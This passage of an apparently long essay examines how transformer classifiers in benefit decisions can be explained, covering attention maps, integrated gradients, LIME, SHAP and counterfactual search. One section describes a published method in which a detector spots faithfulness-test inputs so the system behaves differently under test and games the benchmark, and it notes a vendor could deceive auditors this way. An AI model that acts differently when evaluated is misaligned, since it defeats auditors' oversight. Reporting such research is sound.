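### Models whose log does reveal the logic

A logged linear model does not have this problem. Suppose the agency scored the three cues from the table with the formula

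$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=-1.0+2.0\,d+0.3\,l-0.8\,w$$

where $d$, $l$ and $w$ are 1 if the claim has a doctor's note, a long letter and a mention of part-time work, and 0 otherwise. Claim 4 has only the part-time work, so $s=-1.8$ and the score is 0.14. Anyone with the log entry and the formula can see that part-time work took 0.8 off the total and that a doctor's note would have added 2.0. With the note, the score would have been 0.55, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

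Even if the agency lost the formula's weights, it could recover them from four suitably varied log entries with precise scores, because the model is known to be linear and only four numbers are missing. The logic of a written rule can be even clearer from the log. For example, an entry showing that a claim was refused under rule 7 because no medical report arrived within 28 days contains both the result and the logic behind it.

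Some systems fall between these models and a transformer because people can read each part but cannot readily understand the whole. Scantamburlo and colleagues examined one such system, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England used to support custody decisions. It is a random forest of 509 decision trees with nearly 4.5 million decision points. Each point tests something a police officer would recognise, such as age or number of earlier offences, but even an expert would find it extremely difficult to work out from all of them what effect one feature has. The researchers also point out that experts may be unable to predict what a system will do even when its source code is public.

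They also doubt that a linear model can properly explain a decision to someone who has lost their liberty, because the model has learned correlations and not causes. This is a fair objection to treating the formula as a justification. The weight of −0.8 shows how the model treats part-time work but not why part-time work should count against a claimant. But the claimant can at least see and challenge that weight, which she can't do with BERT's weights.

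### Questioning a stored model

The best argument for traceability is that auditors can run a stored model on cases that never occurred. To distinguish classifier A from classifier B, an auditor can write claim 5 and run the model on it. If the classifier used only ten yes-or-no cues, running all 1,024 combinations would reveal its complete rule.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with altered inputs on the same sentence task that McCoy and colleagues used. A language model first proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as code that returns yes or no for any pair of sentences. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code and ran statistical tests, which left ten patterns associated with a particular label in the training data. A language model then made small edits that removed a pattern but were meant to preserve the correct label,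 and the researchers measured how much the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One of the six was a real counterpart to classifier B's reliance on letter length. Both models were more likely to predict "neutral" when the second sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the first, and removing this pattern lowered the probability of "neutral" by about 11 percentage points. Three other patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, a difference that the training data could not have revealed because both models had learned from the same data.

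The pattern with the strongest association in the data was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test on both models, but the test may have had too few examples, since the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions and the average reported fall was still 7.4 points.

Mahale points out that an effect is always a contrast with something that happened, so an organisation's records determine which effects anyone can estimate later. Most explanation methods for transformers either run the model on altered inputs or read its internal values as it runs. Both approaches need the original letter, the tokenizer and the weights. If the agency deletes version 3.2 of the model, it can no longer use these methods to explain the warehouse worker's score.

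An auditor using replay still has to decide which changes to the input to test. Deleting each word of a 400-word letter in turn takes 400 runs. Deleting every possible pair takes 79,800 runs, or about an hour at 50 milliseconds per run, and deleting every possible group of three takes about six days. There are $2^{400}$ possible combinations of words to delete, far too many to test. Ravuru and Srivastava narrowed the search by testing only patterns they could express as code, and they acknowledge that this misses shortcuts based on topic or style.

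The results also need interpretation. If either of two sentences is enough to pull the score below 0.5, deleting only one leaves the refusal in place, although both matter. Mahale found a related problem in a simulated four-step process. In about one run in ten, the decisive step had a measured effect of exactly zero because its direct influence and its influence through a later step cancelled out. The process was a simple model of an agent, but a word in a transformer can also affect the score along several routes. Even a clear result only describes how the model responds to one change in one letter, and someone still has to work out whether it reflects a general rule.

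### Officials are opaque too

A defender of the classifier could reply, as Caputo does, that a caseworker's reasoning cannot be inspected directly either. People often cannot say accurately what influenced their judgement, so an official who refuses a disability claim may not know whether her stated reasons are the real ones. In Caputo's view, written reasons therefore hold officials accountable for what they say they did, which may differ from what they actually did.

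He also argues that models have an advantage because researchers can inspect a network's internals in ways that are impossible with a brain, though he accepts that current techniques give only limited insight into large models. An auditor can already replay a case by giving the classifier the same letter a thousand times with a different sentence missing each time. A caseworker would remember the first version and might decide differently at another time of day.

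It would be unfair to demand a complete account of the decision process from a classifier when no official could give one, but this objection does not make the classifier's log any more informative. Administrative law has also never relied on knowing what officials were thinking. It requires them to state grounds that other people can check against the file and the statute, and those grounds can be sound or unsound regardless of what the official was thinking. If a caseworker writes that the medical report does not show the required limit on standing, a tribunal can read the report and disagree. A score of 0.38 gives the tribunal no comparable grounds to check, and caseworker 17 could not supply any, having confirmed the refusal after six seconds without opening the letter.

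## Scoring the words: attribution methods and their limits

To find out what lowered the warehouse worker's letter to 0.38, the agency could use an attribution method to score each token's contribution to the output. Software usually displays these scores as coloured highlights over the text. *Virgil* (Ciaperoni, Kutluk and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 43 explanation tools for transformers, many of which score words in this way.

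Scoring individual words is hard. Suppose, for example, that a classifier's score for "conditions met" depends on whether a letter contains the words "no" and "evidence", while the rest of the letter stays fixed.

| Words in the letter | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.5 |
| "no" | 0.5 |
| "evidence" | 0.8 |
| "no evidence" | 0.2 |

Together, "no" and "evidence" lower the score by 0.3. An attribution method has to divide this −0.3 between them, although "evidence" raises the score on its own and lowers it after "no".

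### Attention weights

The cheapest attribution uses numbers that the network computes anyway. Software takes the attention weights of the classification token in the last layer, averages them over the twelve parallel attention steps and ranks the words by the result. A variant called attention rollout also includes the earlier layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its formula for a network with $L$ layers:

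$$\tilde{A}=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)}+I\right)$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for what each position carries over unchanged from the layer below.

An attention weight shows how much of one token's value another token receives, but not how that value affects the score. If "surgery" and "operation" had the same value, the network could shift its attention from one to the other without changing the output. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't separate words that favour the claimant from words that count against her. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compared several methods' explanations of two different categories for the same text. Raw attention and rollout ranked the words identically for both, because neither calculation takes the category into account.

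*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, including replacing the learned weights with equal ones and retraining the model with different random seeds to see how much attention normally varies. The alternative weights did poorly on one of the tests, so they argued that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless. Their experiments used recurrent networks, not transformers.

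*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, did not expect the debate over attention as explanation to end soon. The two sides' main points are now reasonably compatible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* repeats that different attention patterns can produce the same output. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) accepts that attention affects the output only indirectly, but uses it within other explanation methods because it offers complementary information. A public body should therefore not present a raw attention map as the explanation of a score.

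### Integrated gradients and Contrast-CAT

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input number changes slightly. For text, these inputs are the 768 numbers in each token's embedding. A gradient at the finished letter only describes tiny changes, so integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

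In practice, the software:

1. chooses a baseline, such as embeddings that are all zero;
2. moves from the baseline to the letter in small steps and computes the gradient of the score $s$ at each one;
3. averages the gradients for each input number and multiplies the average by that number's distance from the baseline;
4. adds up the 768 results for each token.

For the "no evidence" example, let $n$ and $e$ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present) and suppose the score is $s=0.5+0.3e-0.6ne$, which reproduces all four rows of the table. With both words present, the gradients are −0.6 for "no" and −0.3 for "evidence". They add up to −0.9, three times the actual change in score from 0.5 with neither word to 0.2 with both. Along the straight path from neither word to both, the gradient for "no" averages −0.3, while the gradient for "evidence" starts at +0.3, ends at −0.3 and averages zero.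 These two averages add up to the actual change of −0.3, a property called completeness.

The result depends on the baseline. If the path started from a letter that already contained "evidence", "no" would receive −0.6. The points between the baseline and the letter also don't correspond to real text. Averaging gradients along the path can still make the scores more stable. In a demonstration by Ciaperoni and colleagues with the sentence "The movie was good", a method that used a single gradient gave unstable scores for similar inputs, while integrated gradients was steadier.

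Contrast-CAT adapts the idea to transformers. It compares the letter's internal numbers with those of reference texts to which the model gives almost no probability of the category in question. For a category $c$ with score $f_c$, token $i$ receives

$$I_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell}\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i^{\ell}}\odot\bigl(A_i^{\ell}-R_i^{\ell}\bigr)\right)_j$$

where $A_i^{\ell}$ is the token's list of numbers in layer $\ell$, $R_i^{\ell}$ is the list at the same place in the reference text, and $\hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell}$ is the average attention to the token. The symbol $\odot$ means that the lists are multiplied number by number. Subtracting the reference is meant to remove whatever the letter shares with texts of other categories. To explain a refusal, the agency would use letters that the model was almost certain to accept.

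Contrast-CAT repeats this with 30 references per category. It then deletes the top-ranked words of each map, discards the maps whose deletions lower the probability too little, and averages the rest. Han and colleagues tested it on BERT with four sets of reviews. On Amazon reviews, it scored 0.70 on a measure of how far the probability fell as they deleted top-ranked words, compared with 0.56 for the next-best method and 0.42 for raw attention. The comparison favours Contrast-CAT, because the method picks its maps with much the same kind of test used to grade them.

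### LIME and SHAP

LIME treats the classifier as a black box and fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates it near one case. The method matters for public bodies because the Swedish employment service has used it in decision letters. For a letter, LIME creates many versions with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each, and finds the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z\pi(z)\Bigl(s(z)-b-\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

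Each $z$ is one version of the letter, $z_i$ is 1 if that version keeps word $i$ and 0 if not, and $b$ is a constant. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to versions that resemble the original. Each word's fitted weight is its attribution score.

If all four versions of the example count equally, LIME gives "no" a weight of −0.3 and "evidence" a weight of 0. The fitted formula differs from the classifier's score by 0.15 for every version. If each deleted word halves a version's influence on the fit, the weights become −0.4 and −0.1. Whether "evidence" appears to count against the claimant therefore depends on how the software is set to weight the versions.

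SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the score of feature $j$ among $d$ features as

$$\Phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq[d]\setminus j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup j)-v(J)\bigr)$$

where $v(J)$ is the model's average score when only the features in $J$ have their real values. The formula amounts to adding the words to the text in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the score when it arrives.

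The two words can be added in two orders, and a word's Shapley value is its average effect across both. Adding "no" first leaves the score at 0.5, and adding it after "evidence" lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2, so its Shapley value is −0.3. Adding "evidence" first raises the score by 0.3, and adding it second lowers the score by 0.3, so its value is 0.

A caseworker who saw that zero would probably conclude that "evidence" did not matter, but deleting it from "no evidence" would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.5. The −0.3 for "no" is also misleading, because it suggests that the letter would score 0.5 without the word, when it would score 0.8. Checking with another method may not help, since integrated gradients and the equally weighted version of LIME give the same two numbers.

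For a long letter, SHAP samples combinations of words instead of trying them all. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) found that SHAP took about 12 seconds per text with 5,000 samples, compared with 4 seconds for LIME and 0.02 seconds for integrated gradients.

In larger tests too, attributions are less accurate when features change each other's effect. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) trained small networks on data generated from known formulas and compared attributions with the true importance of each feature. When the formula simply added the features, LIME's rankings had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ones. When the formula multiplied features together, this fell to 0.23, and LIME gave 63% of its total attribution to features that were pure noise. The correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.47 for SHAP and from 0.56 to 0.43 for integrated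 gradients. These networks were trained on tabular data, not text, and some of the error may come from the networks themselves, which may not have learned the true formula.

### Why additive scores do not fit a transformer

LIME explicitly assumes that each word adds a fixed amount to the output, and people tend to read SHAP scores the same way. Leemann and colleagues prove that common transformers can't represent such additive models, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

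Attention computes an average of the tokens' values, not a sum, because softmax makes the weights add up to one. Suppose that in an additive model the word "perfect" adds 1.5 to the output. A text with one "perfect" should get 1.5 and a text with two should get 3.0, but the average of 1.5 and 1.5 is still 1.5. In the simplified transformer used in the proof, a text made up of one repeated word therefore gets the same output however many times the word appears, and adding layers does not change this.

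The proof leaves out position embeddings, which in theory would let a network detect the length of a text and correct for it. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn this correction. To check, they trained standard models that do have position embeddings (BERT, GPT-2 and a smaller relative of BERT) on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule with ten words. On texts that only repeated "perfect", the models' output hardly changed with length. SHAP gave the word too much importance in short texts and too little in long ones, but recovered roughly the right value from a simple network without attention.

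Software can still compute LIME and SHAP scores for a transformer, and the SHAP scores for a letter still add up to the right total. But neither kind of score reliably predicts what would happen if some words were missing, which is how a caseworker or claimant is likely to use them.

SLALOM, the surrogate that Leemann and colleagues propose instead, gives each token two scores. The value $v$ is the token's effect when it stands alone, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts among other tokens:

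$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

$F$ is the log odds of the category, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5. Suppose "surgery" has a value of 2 and "the" has a value of 0.5, and the importances give "surgery" three times the weight of "the". Then "the surgery" has log odds of $0.75\times2+0.25\times0.5=1.625$, or a probability of 0.84. "The" alone would give a probability of 0.62, above the neutral 0.5, but deleting it from the phrase raises the probability to 0.88 because its lower value was reducing the weighted average. A single score for "the" could not describe both its positive effect alone and its negative effect in the phrase.

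Leemann and colleagues measured fidelity by removing up to ten random tokens from film and restaurant reviews and using each method's scores to predict how the output would change. The version of SLALOM designed for this task had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method and took about as long to compute as LIME. It did no better than SHAP on a standard test that uses only the ranking of the words. Its advantage therefore matters more to someone who wants to predict the effect of a change than to someone who only wants a list of top words.

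SLALOM can't reproduce the classifier's score for "no evidence" either, because its output is always an average of the tokens' values. In log odds, "no" has a value of 0 and "evidence" has 1.39, which correspond to scores of 0.5 and 0.8. SLALOM's score for the phrase must therefore fall between 0.5 and 0.8, but the classifier gives it 0.2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM works on single tokens and does not capture the meaning of phrases. Letters about benefits contain many such phrases, including "unable to stand" and "no longer working".

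### Correcting the SHAP scores

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the quantity it divides among the features. In one example, a model has two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is "yes", the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is "no", the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on feature 2. When both features are "yes", feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, but SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives feature 2 a score of 0.25. Feature 1 scores 0 because, as with "evidence", its contribution is an increase when the features are added in one order and an equal decrease in the other.

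Their corrected scores replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. The correction also helps with the phrase "no evidence". If a score of 0.5 is enough to pass, neither word alone guarantees a refusal, but the two together do. Each word therefore gets 0.5, and the caseworker can see that the refusal needed both.

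Calling the original scores flawed is fair if people read a zero as "irrelevant", as they commonly do, although the zero is a correct average. The corrected scores no longer show whether a word pushed the score up or down. Checking a guarantee against every possible input isn't feasible for a complex model, so the researchers' tool, nuSHAP, checks it only against a sample of cases. A word that "guarantees" a refusal in the sample might not do so in the next letter. nuSHAP was tested on eleven datasets, but none of the models was a transformer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between nuSHAP's and SHAP's top features ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers.

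### When an explanation says more than the prediction

Even an exactly computed explanation may reveal nothing about how the model treats other cases. Günther and colleagues formalise this by asking which models a recipient can rule out. Let $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models that fit what she already knows and give her case the same prediction, and let $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ be those among them that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample $S$ of other cases,

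$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a previously possible pattern of predictions on the sample. An earlier version of the work, from 2025, used a stricter measure of how far the explanation narrows the possibilities.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
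|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | the gradient is limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor, a rule such as "no doctor's note means refusal" | a decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |

The negative results have a common explanation. If a model can be arbitrarily complex, someone can alter it in a tiny region to produce any gradient at the claimant's case without changing its predictions on the sample. SHAP scores can be manipulated in the same way, although they depend on a larger part of the input space. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the argument holds for any finite number of them.

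The assumptions in the right-hand column make the explanation useful by linking the claimant's case to similar cases. In the extreme case, if she knows that the model is linear, she can work out the whole formula from the gradient and the prediction. She has to be told that the model is restricted in this way, because even a simple model's explanation is no use to her if she thinks the model could behave in any way at all. Evidence that the gradient is stable around her own case is also enough, even if the model is complicated elsewhere.

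These are worst-case results, proved only for tabular data. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. A trained classifier is unlikely to behave strangely around exactly the warehouse worker's letter, but a claimant who receives only the explanation can't rule this out. The agency can give her better grounds for trusting the explanation, because it has the stored model and can check whether similar letters receive similar scores and attributions.

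### Same prediction, different attribution

When an agency chooses between two equally good models, it may also be choosing which explanations it will later give claimants. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. Thackshanaramana then compared the SHAP feature rankings of each pair of models, using only cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the regression.

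For defendants whom both types of model rated as likely to reoffend, the main factor was earlier convictions in the tree-based model and age in the regression. Both attributions can be faithful, because the models may have used the data differently, but it would be a mistake to treat either as a fact about the defendant.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, which is supported by a mathematical argument that a linear model can't represent features that change each other's effect. The experimental evidence is a little less clear. The study used one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for the regression, which may account for part of the difference. A control experiment found perfect agreement between tree-based models trained with different random seeds, but the seed may hardly matter at that software's default settings.

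The result for simple neural networks is probably the most relevant to a public body that uses transformers. Two networks of the same type, trained on the same data, disagreed substantially in 34% of comparisons, against 10% for two tree-based models. This fits Apicella and colleagues' results for networks with different starting weights. The networks were not transformers, but an agency that retrains its classifier may see the highlights on the same letter change even if the outcome does not.

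Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average correlation between the attributions of several models that agree on a case. When the score was above 0.7, another model's attribution agreed 89% of the time, and when it was below 0.5, 34% of the time. To use the score, the agency would have to keep several trained models. A high score doesn't show that the attribution is faithful to the model that made the decision, since all the models' attributions could be wrong in the same way.

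### Deleting or keeping the top words

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the text. If $R$ is the set of highlighted words and $p$ is the probability of the predicted category, the two standard measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R),\qquad\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(R)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls when the tester deletes the highlighted words, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when the tester keeps only those words, and a smaller fall is better. The text "No evidence" has a refusal probability of 0.8. Highlighting "no" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.3, while highlighting "evidence" gives 0.3 and 0.6, so "no" scores better on both tests.

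The tests don't always agree. If a letter mentions part-time work twice, highlighting one mention may be sufficient, but deleting it changes little because the other remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures and a third, called infidelity, can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity compares the change that an attribution predicts with the change that actually happens:

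$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores and $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the input. Suppose the tester deletes "no", "evidence" or both from "no evidence", equally often. SHAP's scores of −0.3 and 0 then have an infidelity of 0.06, and LIME's alternative scores of −0.4 and −0.1 do better, with 0.04. If the tester always deletes the whole phrase, SHAP has an infidelity of 0 and LIME still has 0.04. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test needs to be justified by the explanation's purpose. For example, a claimant who wants to know whether one sentence caused her claim to be rejected needs a test that deletes single sentences.

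Deletion also produces strange texts. Removing "cannot" from "I cannot stand for more than ten minutes" leaves "I stand for more than ten minutes", and keeping only ten highlighted words leaves a list instead of a letter. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing word or the unfamiliar form of the text.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, gamed the tests by detecting the altered texts they use. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether a text was an ordinary film review, only the highlighted words, or a review with those words deleted. Ordinary reviews went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. When the detector recognised a test text, the software returned the probability that gave the best score. Comprehensiveness, the test that deletes the highlighted words, rose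 from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen ones. The random highlights' combined score on both tests was then better than that of any method in the comparison scored without the manipulation.

A vendor whose contract required a certain comprehensiveness score could use the same trick. An auditor who only sends texts and receives scores might not notice, but one with access to the code could find the detector. Other researchers have suggested retraining the model after deleting the top words, so that incomplete texts are no longer unfamiliar, but the test then examines a different model from the one that refused the claim.

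### What the agency can safely say

The safest statement reports a change to the text and its measured effect on the score. For example, an agency could write, "When we deleted the sentence about part-time work from this letter, version 3.2 gave a score of 0.53 instead of 0.38." Anyone with the stored model can check this. The evidence would be stronger if the agency also replaced the sentence with a neutral one of similar length and got a similar result, because the change in score would then be less likely to come from the gap left by the deletion.

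A statement such as "part-time work accounted for 40% of the refusal" is unreliable because the percentage depends on the attribution method, its baseline and its settings. The claim that "the model counts part-time work against claimants" also covers other letters, so it needs to be tested on them. A low score for a word does not show that the model ignored it.

Attribution can still save the agency a lot of work by suggesting, for example, ten sentences worth testing. At 50 milliseconds per run, the auditor can test all 1,024 combinations of those ten in under a minute. Those runs would also reveal sentences that, like "no" and "evidence", have a different effect together than apart. The test would omit a sentence that the method wrongly ranked eleventh, so the auditor should add any that the claimant or the caseworker considers important.

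## Counterfactual explanations and contesting a decision

If the agency tells the warehouse worker that the letter scores 0.53 without the sentence about part-time work, it has given her a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally the smallest one, that would have changed the outcome. She can understand it without knowing about embeddings or attention, but it is less clear whether it helps her get the refusal overturned.

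### How the search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the idea into a search. Let $x$ be the real input, $x'$ the changed input, $f_w$ the model's score with its weights $w$, and $y'$ the score the person would have needed. The software looks for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

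The squared term penalises missing the needed score, and the distance $d$ penalises moving away from the real input. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily a miss counts. This search changes the input while keeping the network's weights fixed, unlike training, which adjusts the weights to fit the data.

As a distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

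where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how far field $k$ typically lies from its median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a field that varies a lot between people anyway. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares tends to leave most fields unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose that the agency used an online form with two numbers, and that a claimant entered 20 hours of paid work a week and 3 months of medical records. Her score is 0.38. Each hour less would add 0.01 and each extra month of records 0.03. The MADs are 8 hours and 2 months. The software then:

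1. sets the target at 0.5 and starts from random values in both fields;
2. adjusts the values in small steps to minimise the formula with a low $\lambda$ (at 50, the best answer is to change nothing);
3. raises $\lambda$ and repeats, which gives 14.25 hours and a score of 0.44 at 100, and 8.6 hours and a score of 0.494 at 1,000;
4. stops when the score is close enough to the target, at about 8 hours;
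5. repeats the search from other random values and keeps the nearest answer, because a single search on a complicated model can get stuck.

Four more months of records would also have reached 0.5. The software selects the 12 hours because their distance is 12/8 = 1.5, compared with 4/2 = 2 for the records. Without this scaling, the distances would have been 12 for the hours and 4 for the records, and the claimant would have received a different explanation of the same score.

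The search can also return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With a plain squared distance, the search returned race values of 0.9 and −0.3. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search still returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student. The MAD-weighted distance gave readable answers. For example, a black student with an exam score of 28.0 would have had an average predicted grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5. The prediction therefore depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have proved that race had no effect, because a counterfactual includes only some of the facts on which an outcome depends.

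### Why a letter is harder than a form

Software searching for a counterfactual can't adjust the text of a letter in small steps, because there is no word partway between "cannot" and "can". It could adjust the embeddings instead, but the result might not correspond to any words. Similar searches on images often find changes that people can barely see, apparently because the altered image lies just outside the range of real images. Recent methods for text therefore have a language model write edited versions of the letter, which the classifier then scores.

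It is also unclear what makes an edit small. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) used two measures: the share of the text left unedited, and the similarity in meaning according to a separate language model. Changing "cannot" to "can" in "I cannot stand for more than ten minutes" alters one word in eight but reverses the claim, while rewording the sentence as "Standing longer than ten minutes is impossible for me" alters nearly every word and keeps the claim the same. Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that their edits are the smallest possible, and nobody could check every alternative text.

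In one set of experiments, ten language models edited texts to flip their own predictions. Swapping a few opinion words was often enough for film reviews. For judging whether one sentence followed from another, the edits often had to change people, actions or relations. Classifying benefit claimants' letters is probably closer to the second task, since the outcome should depend on what happened to the claimant and not on her tone.

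Counterfactuals are less likely to change a model's prediction when the edits must be small. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked language models for counterfactuals of their own predictions on income data. The share that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% when the models had to keep the edits minimal. *Macro* (2026) trained models to write counterfactuals in several languages. When it dropped the reward for small edits, a larger share of the counterfactuals flipped the label in every language, but the texts became much less fluent.

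An edit can also make a text contradict itself. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) counts cases such as "poor and smooth", where the old opinion remains alongside the new one. Similarly, an edited benefit letter might state both that a claimant has not worked since her operation and that she had to give up part-time work after it.

Even a fluent and consistent edit may be useless to the claimant. The table lists four invented edits to the warehouse worker's letter that would each move the score past 0.5.

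| Change to the letter | New score | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "operation" becomes "surgery" | 0.51 | Nothing about her health or her entitlement has changed |
| "ten minutes" becomes "two minutes" | 0.52 | The new text is false |
| The sentence about part-time work is gone | 0.53 | She can't honestly hide the work, but she can ask whether it should count |
| The letter comes with a medical certificate | 0.61 | She can get a certificate, or point out that she sent one |

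An automatic search would probably return the synonym, which is the smallest edit by either measure. The certificate is the most useful answer, although it adds the most text. The agency should test this edit with the text of a real certificate. A classifier that reads only words might also give 0.61 to a letter that merely mentions a certificate.

### Understanding, trying again and contesting

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

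The case for counterfactual explanations is strongest when the goal is to help people understand a decision. The warehouse worker learns one fact that her score depended on. The EU's Court of Justice has also suggested that telling people how a change in their data would have altered the result can be a suitable explanation.

Researchers use the term "recourse" for advice on how to get a better result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more. With a complicated model, both assumptions can be false even though the counterfactual is true.

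Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that state when a counterfactual's advice holds. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, tells the applicant that any amount of savings above 100 marks is enough as long as she does not open a checking account. It also warns that a new job may change the result. This works for tabular data, where "above 100 marks" is a clear range. A range of written letters would be much harder to describe in this way.

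Recourse also depends on the model staying the same. Wachter and colleagues suggest freezing it for the person concerned, or promising her the outcome if she meets the stated condition in time. A benefits agency could rarely make such a promise, because the statute determines who is entitled. The larger problem is that recourse treats the refusal as correct. The warehouse worker believes she is already eligible, so she is not asking how to become eligible.

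### What makes a decision contestable

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestability as the counterpart of recourse. A person contesting a decision presumes that it may be wrong and looks for evidence that would overturn it. The paper defines "wrong" by comparing the actual decision with two standards. Let $y$ be 1 if the claimant really meets the conditions and 0 if not. Let $x$ be her true data, $\tilde{x}$ the data on file, $p$ the true probability of meeting the conditions given the data, $\hat{p}$ the model's estimate of it, and $\tau$ the threshold.

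| Decision | Definition |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | $d^*=y$ |
| Epistemically correct | $d(x)=1$ if $p(x)>\tau$, otherwise 0 |
| Actual | $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})=1$ if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x})>\tau$, otherwise 0 |

A decision is normatively contestable if $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})\neq d^*$ and epistemically contestable if $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})\neq d(x)$. Suppose 60% of claimants with the warehouse worker's data meet the conditions. With a threshold of 0.5, refusing her claim is epistemically wrong, even if she is among the 40% who do not meet them. If only 30% meet them, refusing her claim is the best guess from the data, but it is normatively wrong if she is one of the 30%.

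Freiesleben and colleagues take most of their examples from lending, where nobody can know in advance whether an applicant will repay. A benefits agency can check whether a claimant meets the conditions now, so it would be a weak defence for refusing a claim to say only that most people with similar letters do not qualify.

### Why common explanations do not prove an error

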